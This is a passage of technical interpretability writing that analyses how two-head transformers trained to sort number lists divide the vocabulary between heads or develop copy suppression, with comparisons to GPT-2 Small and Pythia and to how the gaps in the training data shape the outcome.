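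That explanation is plausible, but the table does not establish it. Regions 2, 5 and 8 are rare because they require a gap of at least 14, so rarity and gap size are correlated. Large gaps may also be harder to handle for other reasons. In region 8, for example, when the current number is 16, head 2 has to score 41 high enough for lists where 41 comes next, but low enough not to override head 1 in the much more common lists that contain a number between 16 and 41.

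In the table, region 1 is about nine times less common than region 9 but has almost the same loss, so lower frequency does not always raise the loss much. Region 1 is still 13 times as common as region 2, though. Regions 2 and 5 have nearly the same frequency and require the same minimum gap, yet the loss in region 2 is almost twice as high, so neither rarity nor distance explains the difference. One possible reason is competition for attention. If the next number is 46 or more, at most four larger numbers remain in the list, whereas a next number between 19 and 31 usually has more above it. Region 6, whose answers are also between 46 and 50, has the lowest loss.

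To separate the effects of rarity and distance, one could train a model on lists in which large gaps are as common as small ones and compare the losses again. Even in the current data, the number of examples in region 2 is not tiny. One pass contains about 3,400, out of 1.35 million predictions after a number.

The regions are also coarse. Urdshals and Urdshals call their definition somewhat arbitrary and say they could have divided region 3 further. Region 3 includes a jump from 6 to 25, for example, which is longer than some jumps in region 2. Most predictions in region 3 involve much smaller gaps, so its low average loss is weak evidence of low loss on the larger ones.

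### How much varies between models

Urdshals and Urdshals trained the baseline model with three random seeds, which give it different starting weights. The number of ranges differed by at most one between seeds, and their other results held. They do not expect the main findings to depend on the seed but did not check this systematically. Three runs cannot show how reliable splitting is, because even if only half of all seeds produced it, all three runs would still show it one time in eight.

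McDougall's model is an independent example of splitting, but it has about three ranges, compared with five in the run described above. Urdshals and Urdshals saw smaller differences between seeds. The training settings may have differed, and McDougall's description is approximate, so it could omit a small range. The evidence that heads divide the vocabulary is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular boundary. For example, the finding that head 2 copies 12 comes from one trained model.

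Two heads also divide the numbers in models with three or four heads, at least for part of training. Without weight decay or layer normalisation, the division still forms but is noisier. The size of the ranges depends on the training data.

The evidence that each head in the split model handles its own ranges comes from reading the weights. Urdshals and Urdshals report head ablations only for a model with copy suppression. If their reading of the split model is right, replacing head 1's output with its average should mainly damage predictions of numbers such as 27, and doing the same to head 2 should mainly damage predictions of numbers such as 41. This would be a simple test of the division if it covered answers from all five ranges.

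### Retraining a split model

The division is stable as long as the training data stay the same, but training on different data can undo it. Urdshals and Urdshals trained the finished baseline model further on the closely spaced lists, where a typical list covers about 20 neighbouring numbers, compared with more than 40 in the original data. The model moved from vocabulary splitting to copy suppression, in which one head copies every number and the other has a negative OV diagonal.

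They describe a smooth path between the two arrangements. The head that covers fewer numbers gradually loses them to the other head. Once it has none left, the diagonal of its OV circuit turns negative. The model can keep sorting throughout because copying strength can move from one head to the other in small steps.

The reverse change did not occur when Urdshals and Urdshals took a model that had developed copy suppression on the closely spaced lists and trained it further on the original data. The model kept copy suppression, although training from scratch on the same data produces a split model. The arrangement of the heads therefore depends on the order in which a model sees its data as well as on the data it saw last.

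## Copy suppression: one head's OV circuit works against another's

Urdshals and Urdshals also trained a two-head model from scratch on the closely spaced lists, where neighbouring numbers differ by 2.2 on average. That model developed copy suppression. Over the whole vocabulary, head 2 has a positive OV diagonal and head 1 has a negative one, and both heads attend to roughly the same numbers. When they attend to a 27, head 2 raises the logit of 27 and head 1 lowers it by a smaller amount. A single, slightly weaker copying head would seemingly do the same job, so it isn't obvious what the model gains from having two.

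### How a copying head turns negative

The model develops much as the baseline does until the heads divide the numbers between them. It forms more ranges than the baseline, and they keep changing as head 1 loses numbers to head 2. Meanwhile, the model's measured complexity falls and its loss rises on the original, more widely spaced lists, which it never trains on. When head 1's ranges can't get any smaller, the complexity reaches its minimum and a negative diagonal starts to form in head 1. By the end, the diagonal covers every number, and head 2 copies every number.

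While the heads divide the numbers, their QK circuits have a periodic pattern that matches the ranges in the OV circuits. Afterwards, the two QK circuits look alike across the whole vocabulary. The name "copy suppression" fits only because of this resemblance, since a negative diagonal in one head's OV circuit counteracts the other head's copying only if both heads attend to the same numbers.

Urdshals and Urdshals attribute the switch to weight decay. The gaps in these lists vary so little that the model gains too little from a second copying head to keep weight decay from shrinking head 1's weights. Once those weights are too small compared with the other head's, head 1 can't dominate a range, but it can still slightly adjust the other head's output, and it does so over the whole vocabulary. This explanation fits the order of events, though they did not test it by varying the strength of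 weight decay. It explains why head 1 stops handling its own ranges, but not why the diagonal turns negative, since a small positive diagonal would also be a small adjustment.

### Three and four heads

With more than two heads, suppression also appears on the original lists, where two heads only split the vocabulary. In the three-head run, all three heads copy overlapping ranges at step 133. They then divide the numbers three ways, and head 3 gets only a small range. Around step 5,900, head 3's OV diagonal becomes negative and its QK circuit loses its division into ranges, while heads 1 and 2 keep splitting the numbers as in the baseline. According to the 2024 post on these experiments, head 3's OV circuit becomes roughly proportional to the negative of the sum of the other two. The loss on closely spaced lists drops at this transition, and no other measure shows the transition. This hints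 that suppression helps particularly with close neighbours, which the two-head model was also being trained on when it developed suppression.

The two accounts of the four-head model don't quite match. In the paper's appendix, heads 1, 3 and 4 split the numbers unevenly while head 2 suppresses. After about 87,000 steps, heads 3 and 4 copy similar ranges. From about step 150,000, head 3 copies everything, and heads 1 and 4 make minor adjustments. In the 2024 post, heads 1 and 4 split the numbers much as the baseline's heads do. Head 2 turns negative around step 5,000, and head 3 overlaps with head 4 until about step 100,000, when it starts to resemble the single head of a one-head model.

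In both accounts, at the end of training, head 2 suppresses the whole vocabulary and head 3 copies it. The accounts differ on how many heads initially split the numbers, on the timing, and on whether the split between heads 1 and 4 still matters late in training. The paper's main text summarizes the result as two splitting heads plus extra heads that copy or suppress everything, which is closer to the post than to the paper's appendix.

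Head 1 in the two-head run and head 3 in the three-head run both held the smallest share of the numbers before turning negative. The post describes head 2 of the four-head model in the same way. But a head with a small range does not always turn negative. The appendix describes head 4 as starting with a very small range and later copying more numbers instead of suppressing them.

### Why suppression is hard to train away

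The retraining runs showed that a split model can change into a suppressing one, but not the reverse. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest two related reasons. First, the suppressing model has a considerably lower local learning coefficient, a complexity measure that is low when many nearby parameter settings work almost equally well. They expect a model to have more trouble leaving such a broad region. Second, they argue that there is a smooth path from splitting to suppression but none in the other direction.

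The argument from breadth has a gap because the coefficient is always computed on the model's training data. The low value therefore describes the loss on closely spaced lists. Changing the training data changes the loss surface, so a region that was broad for the old lists may be narrow for the new ones.

The argument from the path is also incomplete, because a smooth path can be followed in either direction. Suppose both heads attend identically, and attending to 27 adds 20 to its logit through head 2 and subtracts 4 through head 1. The total is 16, and it stays at 16 if the two contributions become 16 and 0, then 8 and 8, then 0 and 16. Leaving normalisation aside, the model could move along this line in either direction without changing a prediction. The two directions could still differ in whether the loss falls along the way. A tiny new range for head 1 may not lower the loss until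 the head's QK circuit has adapted to it, in which case nothing would push head 1 to start one. Measuring the loss on the original lists at points between a suppressing model and a split one would show whether there is a barrier.

### What happens when a head is removed

To find out what head 1 contributes, Urdshals and Urdshals ablated each head in turn. Without head 1, the accuracy stayed the same and the loss rose slightly, so head 2 does nearly all the sorting. Removing either head also raised the entropy of the predictions, meaning that the probability was less concentrated on a few tokens.

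With head 1 in place, both entropy and loss are lower. Lower entropy alone could come from confident wrong answers, but the lower loss means that the model gives more probability to the right number on average. Urdshals and Urdshals conclude that the suppressing head slightly raises the model's confidence, and that this makes it better than a head that is switched off.

The first half of that conclusion is well supported, though it's also largely to be expected. A model that already sorts every list correctly can only lower its loss by giving the right numbers more probability, so any head that helps lower the loss will look like one that raises confidence.

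The comparison with a switched-off head is weaker evidence. Head 2 was trained alongside a head that subtracts from its output, and it isn't retrained after the ablation. A model trained with only one head might do just as well. The one-head run used the original lists, so it doesn't show whether this is true.

### Can a negative diagonal raise confidence?

The four-token example earlier showed that a negative diagonal can help or hurt depending on where its head attends. The condition is easy to write down. Let $c$ be the strength of head 2's copying and $b$ the strength of head 1's suppression. Let $p$ be the attention head 2 gives to a number and $q$ the attention head 1 gives to it. If both OV circuits are zero off the diagonal, and we ignore the direct path and normalisation, the right number's logit exceeds a rival's by

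$$c\,(p_{\text{right}} - p_{\text{rival}}) - b\,(q_{\text{right}} - q_{\text{rival}})$$

Urdshals and Urdshals do not make this calculation, and the figures below are invented. In this example, $c = 20$, $b = 4$, and head 2 puts 0.55 of its attention on the right number and 0.35 on the rival. The last column counts only the right number and the rival.

| Head 1's attention | On the right number | On the rival | Lead | Probability of the right number |
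|---|---|---|---|---|
| No head 1 | – | – | 4.0 | 98.2% |
| Same as head 2 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 3.2 | 96.1% |
| Same order, but flatter | 0.50 | 0.40 | 3.6 | 97.3% |
| Reversed | 0.35 | 0.55 | 4.8 | 99.2% |

If both heads attend identically, head 1 removes a fifth of the right number's lead over the rival. It removes less if its attention pattern is the same but flatter, as smaller QK weights would make it. Head 1 widens the lead only if it attends more to the rival than to the right number, which seems unlikely to be the general pattern because the two QK circuits look so similar. Even then, it can only reduce the right number's lead over numbers that aren't in the list, because neither head attends to them. In the reversed case, that lead falls from 11 to 9.6.

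Off-diagonal entries offer a way out that needs no difference in attention. Suppose head 1 also adds 2 to the right number's logit when it attends fully to the rival, and subtracts 2 from the rival's when it attends fully to the right number. With the same attention as head 2, the lead becomes

$$3.2 + 0.35 \times 2 + 0.55 \times 2 = 5.0$$

Entries of about 0.9 would already be enough to break even.

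The off-diagonal entries could equally belong to head 2. In the earlier example of close neighbours, the right number won by 2.55 because of such entries, though it got only 0.45 of the attention and its upper neighbour got 0.55. A second head with the same attention and a plain diagonal of −2 would subtract 0.9 from the right number and 1.1 from the neighbour, increasing the lead to 2.75.

A suppressing head whose OV circuit is purely diagonal therefore helps only when the copying head attends too much to the wrong number, which should be common in lists of closely spaced numbers. This explanation needs the fewest assumptions, and it would fit both the similar QK circuits and the kind of data the model was trained on. If it is right, removing head 1 should also do the most harm when the next two numbers are close together.

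The remaining possibility is that head 1 raises confidence by shrinking the final vector, which layer normalisation divides by its spread. If head 2's output made up the whole vector and head 1's output were a scaled-down negative of it, the lead and the spread would both fall by a fifth, and the lead would be 4 again after normalisation. To raise the lead above 4, head 1 would also have to cancel something that enlarges the vector without helping the right number. Part of this cancellation might not show in the OV heat map, because the residual stream has 96 dimensions and there are only 52 logits, so at least 44 directions affect the spread but no logit directly. The ablation cannot separate this effect from the others, because replacing head 1's output with its average also changes the spread.

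Urdshals and Urdshals do not establish which of these routes their model uses. They could test the attention route by giving head 1 the attention weights of head 2, and the normalisation route by holding the scale factor fixed during the ablation. They could test the rest by setting head 1's off-diagonal OV entries to zero.

### The original case in GPT-2 Small

The term "copy suppression" comes from research on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI. Callum McDougall, who also set the sorting challenge, was studying heads in the model that seemed to push against the right answer in narrow tests. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what one of these heads, L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10), does on ordinary text. If earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, L10H7 attends back to that token and lowers its logit. For instance, after "All's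 fair in love and", earlier layers favour a second "love". L10H7 lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

Both of L10H7's circuits fit this description. For 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, the OV circuit lowers that token's own logit so much that it is among the ten most reduced. Most of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the". To test the QK circuit, McDougall and colleagues gave the head a query that stood for a predicted token, and in 95.72% of cases the head attended most to that same token. They then removed everything the head does except attending to predicted tokens and lowering their logits, and 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

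That QK circuit has no equivalent in the sorting model. L10H7 comes after the copying heads and receives their output, so it can attend to whatever they are about to predict. The sorting heads work in parallel in one layer, so head 1 cannot respond to head 2's prediction. It can attend to the same numbers only because its own QK circuit leads it there. Urdshals and Urdshals acknowledge this difference and add that the GPT-2 circuit includes a perceptron layer, which their model lacks. The two cases are similar in their negative diagonal and shared attention targets.

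L10H7 also raises the entropy of the model's predictions, making the model less overconfident, whereas most heads in GPT-2 Small lower it. McDougall and colleagues don't claim that the head forms for this reason. It might form because early heads learn to copy words too readily and a later head learns to reduce that copying. In GPT-2, which uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, it might also offset a built-in tendency to repeat the current token. However, they found weaker copy suppression in language models that use separate matrices, so this last theory can't be the whole explanation.

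They proposed testing the theory about excessive copying by using saved checkpoints to see when each kind of head appears. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, did something close to this with Pythia, a family of open language models with many saved checkpoints. They used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". For a period early in training, the models give the repeated name, "John", a higher probability than "Mary". In the model with 160 million parameters, accuracy at choosing between the two names falls as low as 32%. At that point several heads already copy the repeated name, while the head that will later suppress it puts less than 1% of its attention on the name's second mention. A thousand steps later, that share is 85%.

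Dahiya and Blondin also transplanted the suppressing head's final weights into the early checkpoint. Across three model sizes, this closed 35% to 68% of the gap between the early and final preference for the right name, which is good evidence that suppression is part of what fixes the early mistake. Copying came first and suppression later, as in the sorting runs, but Dahiya and Blondin do not know why copying develops first. Unlike head 1 in the sorting model, which had been a copying head, the Pythia head was barely engaged before it began to suppress. It also improves accuracy by making a wrong answer less likely, whereas the sorting model was already accurate.

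### Confidence, and lists with mistakes in them

Urdshals and Urdshals reconcile the two results by proposing that copy suppression calibrates the copying head. A language model is often wrong, so it benefits from less confidence, while a sorting model that is always right benefits from more. This explanation is reasonable, but it is close to the general claim that training keeps heads that lower the loss. It would be more informative if suppression reversed its effect when the task became uncertain.

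Urdshals and Urdshals have a run that could have tested this. They went through the training data once and swapped neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists with a probability of 40% divided by the gap between them, so 12 and 13 would swap 40% of the time and two numbers ten apart 4% of the time. In uniformly drawn lists, this swaps roughly one neighbouring pair in six. Since a swap is always less likely than no swap, they think the best strategy is still to sort, but with the probability more spread out.

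This model's OV circuits came to look like opposites, with head 2 copying and head 1 suppressing. Its QK circuits behaved unlike those of any other model the researchers trained, and they wrote in their 2024 post that they did not understand why. The local learning coefficient never dropped, though the combined rank of the circuits did. The loss on correctly sorted lists fell throughout training but did not get as low as the baseline's.

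The paper classifies this arrangement inconsistently. A figure caption describes the run as the only two-head model with copy suppression, but the model trained on closely spaced lists has it too. Elsewhere, Urdshals and Urdshals classify the specialisation produced by perturbed data as a separate kind, because the heads have opposite OV circuits but different QK circuits. This classification is better, because a head with a negative OV diagonal does not suppress another head's copying if the two attend to different tokens. By the margin calculation, different attention is also one of the things that can make a negative diagonal increase confidence.

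If the calibration account is right, head 1 reduces overconfidence in this model, so removing it should make the predictions more concentrated. Urdshals and Urdshals report the entropy test only for the model trained on closely spaced lists.

### Self-repair

Copy suppression complicates ablation experiments. When researchers remove a component from a language model, later components often make up for some of the loss, which is called self-repair. A suppressing head can contribute to this without doing anything new, because it acts only on tokens that earlier heads predict. If the copying head no longer predicts a token, the suppressing head stops attending back to it and stops lowering that token's score. McDougall and colleagues removed the three heads that copy the right name in GPT-2 Small and attributed 39% of the resulting self-repair to two suppressing heads. Much of the rest came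 from backup heads, which attend less to a name while other heads are copying it and start copying it themselves when those heads stop.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes one such backup head, whose direct contribution to the right name's lead rises from 0.07 logits in the intact model to 0.21 when the main copying heads are removed. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that repair around one of the copying heads grew during fine-tuning on the name task. One hypothesis is that more backup heads formed.

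Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is always the release of something already present. They turned a component's signal down in steps, past zero to its opposite, rather than deleting the component, and measured how later components responded. In four language models that judged statements true or false, most of the components they tested responded roughly in proportion, with no threshold at which a backup switched on. They call a component a counterweight if its contribution rises as the signal falls. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task also responded roughly in proportion, and all seven were counterweights.

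The seven heads need not all have negative diagonals, because the definition depends on how a head's contribution changes, not on whether it starts out negative. A backup head whose contribution goes from 0.07 to 0.21 could also qualify. Ahmad and colleagues also found that rescaling by the final normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked in the four larger models. This is only a weak reason to doubt that normalisation explains the sorting result, because those models have many layers and the sorting model has one.

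Suppression also seems to shrink as language models grow. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much the two strongest suppressing heads in each Pythia model subtract from the right name's lead over the wrong one. The heads subtracted about 1.1 logits, or 25% of the lead, in the model with 410 million parameters, but only 0.2 logits, or 5%, in the model with 12 billion. The researchers then removed enough copying heads to take half a logit from each model's lead. The smaller model recovered slightly more than it lost, while the larger one was still about 0.38 logits short. The larger model recovered less partly because it had less suppression to release and partly because its other components responded more weakly.

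Gupta and colleagues suspect that smaller models overshoot, favouring the right name too strongly in their middle layers and correcting for it later. In four of the six models, the right name's lead peaked before the last layer, and during training suppression broadly grew along with the overshoot. This evidence is suggestive at best, because they observed the checkpoints without intervening on them.

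Neither self-repair nor the correction of an overshoot can explain the suppressing head in the sorting model. Both heads read the same input, so removing head 2 does not change head 1's output, and head 1 still subtracts from the numbers it attends to. There is also no earlier layer whose overshoot head 1 could correct. If head 1 has a use, it must come from how the two heads' outputs add up on lists like those the model was trained on.

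## How the training data decide between splitting, suppression and a single head

Two heads divide the numbers when trained on the original lists, but one head suppresses the other when the lists are closely spaced. To find out which property of the lists causes this difference, Urdshals and Urdshals trained two-head models on 35 datasets. Nineteen datasets led to vocabulary splitting, seven to copy suppression, eight to one-head sorting, in which the other head contributes almost nothing, and one to none of these. When the outcome varied between random seeds, they counted the most common one. They attribute most of the variation between datasets to the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists.

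### Gaps, and four ways to change them

The gap, written δ, is the difference between two neighbouring numbers in a sorted list. The list 3, 5, 8, 15 has gaps of 2, 3 and 7. Their mean is 4, and their variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is (4 + 1 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. The list 3, 7, 11, 15 has the same mean gap, but all its gaps are 4, so the variance is 0. For a whole dataset, the mean and variance are calculated over the gaps from all lists together. The baseline data have a mean gap of 4.7 and a variance of 14.7.

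The simplest way to change the gaps is to change the length of the lists, which Urdshals and Urdshals varied from 3 to 25 numbers. They also enlarged the vocabulary to 102 and 202 tokens while keeping ten numbers per list. In both cases the mean and the variance change together. If a list contains $\ell$ different numbers drawn uniformly from $N$ possible ones, counting gives

$$\bar\delta = \frac{N+1}{\ell+1}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\ell}{\ell+2}\,\bar\delta\,(\bar\delta - 1)$$

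These formulas match the reported means to within 3% and the reported variances almost exactly. According to the formulas, gaps are smaller and less variable in longer lists, so neither method can separate the effect of the mean from that of the variance.

The third method, which produced the closely spaced lists of the earlier sections, removes lists with large average gaps. The average gap of a ten-number list is the distance from its smallest to its largest number, divided by nine, so this method removes lists that span a wide range. A list can be removed only if its average gap is more than 70% of the largest average in the dataset, and the probability of removal rises from zero at that threshold to one at the largest average. Urdshals and Urdshals repeated the procedure until the mean gap reached the value they wanted. The variance again falls with the mean, from 6.3 at a mean of 3.3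 to 1.6 at a mean of 2.0.

Only the fourth method changes the variance of the gaps while barely changing their mean. It draws nine gaps uniformly from an allowed range, such as 2 to 8, and adds them up one by one to form a list. It discards lists that don't fit between 0 and 50 and shifts the rest by a random amount. Nine gaps that fit into 50 can average at most 5.6, so discarding the longer lists keeps the mean down. When the allowed range widens from 2–9 to 2–27, the mean only rises from 5.0 to 5.2, but the variance rises from 4.9 to 11.0. However, these lists never contain a gap of 1, the most common gap in the baseline data.

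### Why closer numbers should lead to narrower ranges

Among models that split the vocabulary, the gaps affect the number of ranges. With lists of 20 numbers, the model forms more and narrower ranges than the baseline and keeps them until the end of training. *Measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers* reports that with a vocabulary of 202, the number of ranges stays the same and each range grows.

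Urdshals and Urdshals explain this starting from their example of 10, 12, 15, where only attention can favour 12 over 15. If the scaled attention score falls by $g$ with each step to the right along a QK row, the smaller of two numbers $\delta$ apart gets $e^{g\delta}$ times as much attention as the larger. When $\delta$ halves, $g$ has to double to keep the same ratio, so closer numbers need a steeper fall in attention.

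The next premise is that a narrower range allows a steeper fall. For weights of a given overall size, the drop from a row's highest score to its lowest is limited. If the largest possible drop is 7, a head that has to rank numbers over 14 steps can fall by 0.5 per step, and a head that ranks numbers over 7 steps can fall by 1. A head that copies only part of the vocabulary doesn't have to rank the numbers outside its ranges, so it can use most of its drop within them. Smaller mean gaps should therefore produce narrower ranges, and so more of them.

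A model can tell close numbers apart with steeper attention, but it can also use the off-diagonal OV entries described earlier. A one-head model also sorts every list correctly without splitting the vocabulary into ranges. The argument can therefore explain why narrower ranges help, but it doesn't show that a model needs them.

The premise about width is incomplete because a head usually has several ranges, which compete for its attention. When the current number is 6, head 2 of the baseline model copies both 7 and 35. Its scores can't return to their full height at 32, where its next range begins, or it would attend to 35 in lists where 7 comes next. The head therefore has to use some of the available drop in score to keep the distant range low.

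Narrow ranges also have a drawback. When a boundary falls between the next number and the one after it, the two belong to different heads, and neither head's slope compares them. This happens more often when there are more ranges, which may be one reason ranges don't keep shrinking. Urdshals and Urdshals instead think that ranges shrink until softmax puts nearly all the attention on one number, after which a steeper slope would barely reduce the loss.

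### The mean QK gradient

To test the argument, Urdshals and Urdshals measured how steeply attention falls within each active region, the part of a QK circuit where a head attends to numbers it copies. For a region $R$ with $n$ rows that runs from column $j$ to column $k$, the gradient is

$$\nabla^{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in R}\frac{w_{i,j} - w_{i,k}}{k - j}$$

where $w_{i,j}$ is the QK entry in row $i$ and column $j$. If a row starts on the diagonal, the calculation starts one column further right, since a number never follows itself. The mean QK gradient of a model, $\hat\nabla$, adds up the region gradients, weighted by how often each region contains the correct next number. It then divides by the average size of the QK weights, so that a model can't reach a high value just by having large weights.

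In the baseline model, the region gradients are larger for narrow ranges, which fits the premise about width. In the regions next to the diagonal, the gradient is 0.00082 for the range 0–4 and 0.00074 for 46–50, each with five numbers, and between 0.00026 and 0.00043 for the three ranges with 13 or 14 numbers. However, both narrow ranges are at the ends of the number line, where attention may be steeper for other reasons.

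Across models, a straight line fitted to the product of the mean gap and the mean gradient gives

$$\bar\delta \cdot \hat\nabla = 0.004\,\bar\delta + 0.468$$

Among the datasets that led to splitting, the mean gap runs from 2.3 to 18.3. Over that interval the line rises from 0.477 to 0.541, so the product of the gradient and the mean gap increases by only 13% while the mean gap grows eightfold. The gradient must therefore fall about sevenfold. Urdshals and Urdshals also found that the ranges widen roughly in proportion to the mean gap.

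The number of ranges is the vocabulary size divided by their width. If that width is proportional to the mean gap, then for uniformly drawn lists the vocabulary size cancels out and the number of ranges is proportional to $\ell + 1$. This agrees with the run that kept the same number of ranges when the vocabulary grew to 202. It also predicts that the baseline's five ranges should become nine or ten with lists of 20.

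It also means that these runs can't separate an effect of the gaps from an effect of list length. The closely spaced lists help separate the two because they have smaller gaps than the baseline lists but also contain ten numbers. The model trained on them formed more ranges than the baseline before suppression took over, which suggests that the gaps matter independently of list length.

The nearly constant product is weaker support than it looks, because the gradient is by definition a drop divided by a width. If the drop, relative to the weights, is similar in all the models, the gradient will be smaller where ranges are wider. The fit would then mostly reflect that wider gaps go with wider ranges, and wouldn't show that the need for steep attention is the cause.

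Urdshals and Urdshals also list several approximations. They assume that all gaps in a dataset equal the mean, that every row falls in a straight line, and that all rows in a region are equally common. The first assumption is rough even for the baseline data, where the gaps have a mean of 4.7 and a standard deviation of 3.8.

Urdshals and Urdshals acknowledge that they did not raise or lower the slopes in a trained model to see whether the gap it sorts best would change. If their argument is right, steeper slopes should improve predictions especially for close numbers.

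### What selects the arrangement

The argument so far concerns models that split. Whether a model splits at all seems to depend more on how much the gaps vary. The table below groups the 35 datasets by method and gives the variance of the gaps, with the number of datasets in parentheses. The runs with different list lengths include the baseline.

| Method | One-head sorting | Copy suppression | Vocabulary splitting | Other |
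|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed range of allowed gaps (mean 4.0–5.2) | 2.0–6.8 (5) | 7.6–10.5 (5) | 10.8–11.0 (4) | – |
| Lists with large average gaps removed (mean 2.0–3.3) | 1.6 (1) | 2.2–2.7 (2) | 3.9–6.3 (2) | – |
| Different list lengths (mean 2.0–13.3) | 1.9–2.3 (2) | – | 2.6–65.2 (11) | 93.5 (1) |
| Larger vocabulary (mean 9.4–18.3) | – | – | 63.9–265.8 (2) | – |

The datasets with a fixed range of allowed gaps are the most informative. One head does all the sorting when the largest allowed gap is 11 or less, suppression appears at 12, and splitting appears at 21. The mean gap can hardly explain these changes, because it is 4.0 in the smallest set, with gaps from 2 to 6, and stays between 4.8 and 5.2 in the rest.

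Small differences in the training data separate suppression from splitting. The highest variance that gave suppression was 10.5, and the lowest that gave splitting was 10.8. By counting, only about one list in 74 contains a gap of 20 or 21 when the allowed gaps run from 2 to 21. The outcome probably depends on the variance, or something that rises with it, and not just on the random seed, even if more seeds would shift the exact boundary. Suppression occurred on the five datasets with the lowest variance and splitting on the other four, and assigning the same nine outcomes at random would produce this arrangement only once in 126 times.

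The four splitting datasets in this group are nearly identical, though. Few lists have room for a gap above 21, so allowing gaps of up to 27 raises the variance only from 10.8 to 11.0. Those runs are better evidence of how repeatable splitting is than of what happens at higher variance.

### Weight decay and the weaker head

Urdshals and Urdshals explain the order of the three arrangements by extending their weight-decay account of suppression. When gaps vary more than in the suppression case, both heads improve the predictions enough to keep their weights. When gaps vary less, the suppressing head's small corrections improve the predictions too little to offset weight decay, and the head shrinks to almost nothing.

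As evidence, Urdshals and Urdshals compare the sizes of the heads. They take the root mean square of the weights in each head's matrices, leaving out the embedding and unembedding. The relative weight norm is the smaller head's value divided by the sum for both heads. It is 0.5 if the heads are equally large and near 0 if one is inactive. The three arrangements fall into separate bands of this norm. Urdshals and Urdshals had classified the models from their circuits, without using the norms, so the separation isn't a result of how they sorted the models.

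A low norm is almost part of the definition of one-head sorting. The gap between suppression and splitting is more interesting, because the definition of a negative diagonal doesn't require the head to be small. But we can't conclude from the norms that weight decay caused the switch, since a head that makes only small corrections would have small weights whatever caused it to lose its ranges. The suppressing heads of the three-head and four-head models are in the same chart but aren't quite comparable, because three equal heads would each have a relative norm of a third.

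Varying weight decay would be a better test. Urdshals and Urdshals expect the thresholds to depend on it but did not check. They trained models without weight decay only on the baseline data, where the heads divide the numbers anyway. If their account is right, a model trained without weight decay on gaps from 2 to 8 should keep two active heads.

A surplus head could also fall silent for other reasons. In the simplified attention model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), redundant heads keep adding variance unless the attention normalisation suppresses them, so silencing a head would help even without a penalty on its weights. That model has no output matrix through which a head could be silenced, so the result may not apply to models that have one. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) study an exactly solvable model in *Attention Head Specialization* and also find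 that the structure of the data and regularisation (which includes weight decay) together affect how heads specialise.

Urdshals and Urdshals call data with little variance simple, but they also don't explain why varied gaps should make a second head useful. Their argument about slopes suggests a possible reason. If all gaps are between 2 and 6, the next number is at most 6 above the current one, so a QK row has few candidates to rank and a single head can rank them steeply. If gaps can reach 21, the values in the row have to keep falling over some 20 columns and still separate numbers that are 2 apart. Dividing the vocabulary would shorten the range that each head has to rank.

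Qi and Zhong's one-head model gives some support to the idea that training orders a row only up to the largest gap in the lists. Their lists have no gap above 6, and the head attends less to numbers 7 or more above the current one than to the current number itself. This does no harm because none of those numbers can come next.

If this explanation is right, what matters is the length of the stretch that the possible gaps cover, and the variance is only a stand-in for it. A dataset whose only allowed gaps are 2, 3, 9 and 10 would separate the two. By counting, its mean gap would be about 4.8 and its variance about 11.1, slightly above that of any dataset in the group. But its largest gap would be 10, and a model trained on all gaps from 2 to 10 needs only one head. A model trained on the new dataset should therefore split the vocabulary if the variance determines the outcome, but one head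 should still be enough if the length of the stretch does.

### Where the order breaks down

Urdshals and Urdshals conclude that for similar mean gaps, rising variance leads from one-head sorting through copy suppression to vocabulary splitting. That holds within each method, with one exception at the top of the scale, but not when datasets from different methods are put side by side. These are all the datasets with a mean gap of 2.7 or less, in order of variance:

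| Dataset | Mean gap | Variance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered lists of 10 | 2.0 | 1.6 | One-head sorting |
| Lists of 25 | 2.0 | 1.9 | One-head sorting |
| Filtered lists of 10 | 2.2 | 2.2 | Copy suppression |
| Lists of 23 | 2.2 | 2.3 | One-head sorting |
| Lists of 22 | 2.3 | 2.6 | Vocabulary splitting |
| Filtered lists of 10 | 2.4 | 2.7 | Copy suppression |
| Lists of 21 | 2.4 | 2.9 | Vocabulary splitting |
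| Lists of 20 | 2.5 | 3.3 | Vocabulary splitting |
| Filtered lists of 10 | 2.7 | 3.9 | Vocabulary splitting |
| Lists of 18 | 2.7 | 4.3 | Vocabulary splitting |

As the variance rises from 2.2 to 2.9, the outcome changes at every step and sometimes returns to an earlier one. Lists of 22 lead to splitting at a variance of 2.6, while filtered lists with slightly more variance lead to suppression. A few more seeds might remove some of these reversals, since the differences in variance are small.

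There is no single gap variance at which models start to split. A variance of 3.9 leads to splitting in the filtered lists with a mean gap of 2.7, but to one-head sorting in the fixed-range dataset with allowed gaps of 2 to 8 and a mean of 4.8. Dividing the variance by the square of the mean doesn't produce a common threshold either. This ratio is 0.40 for the fixed-range dataset with allowed gaps of 2 to 21, which leads to splitting, and 0.47 for the filtered lists with a mean gap of 2.4, which lead to suppression.

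Urdshals and Urdshals warn that datasets made by different methods have different distributions even when their mean gaps match. Some of these differences could affect the heads. In this table's datasets, roughly a third to a half of all gaps are 1, the hardest for attention to resolve, whereas the fixed-range datasets have no gaps of 1. A second head may therefore become useful at a lower variance in this table's datasets.

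List length could have its own effect. A list of 21 with a mean gap of 2.4 spans nearly the whole vocabulary, while a filtered list of ten with the same mean gap spans only about 22 neighbouring numbers. After the smallest number, 20 larger ones compete for attention in the long list and nine in the short one. With more competition, it might help if each head copied fewer numbers. Nobody has tested this, but it would fit the fact that long lists lead to splitting at a variance where filtered lists still lead to suppression.

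The runs with different list lengths also suggest that suppression may not be a necessary stage between splitting and a single head. Two heads divide the numbers for lists of 22, one head sorts lists of 23, and no list length lies between them. Suppression might occur only in a very narrow range there, or it might depend on something particular to the other datasets.

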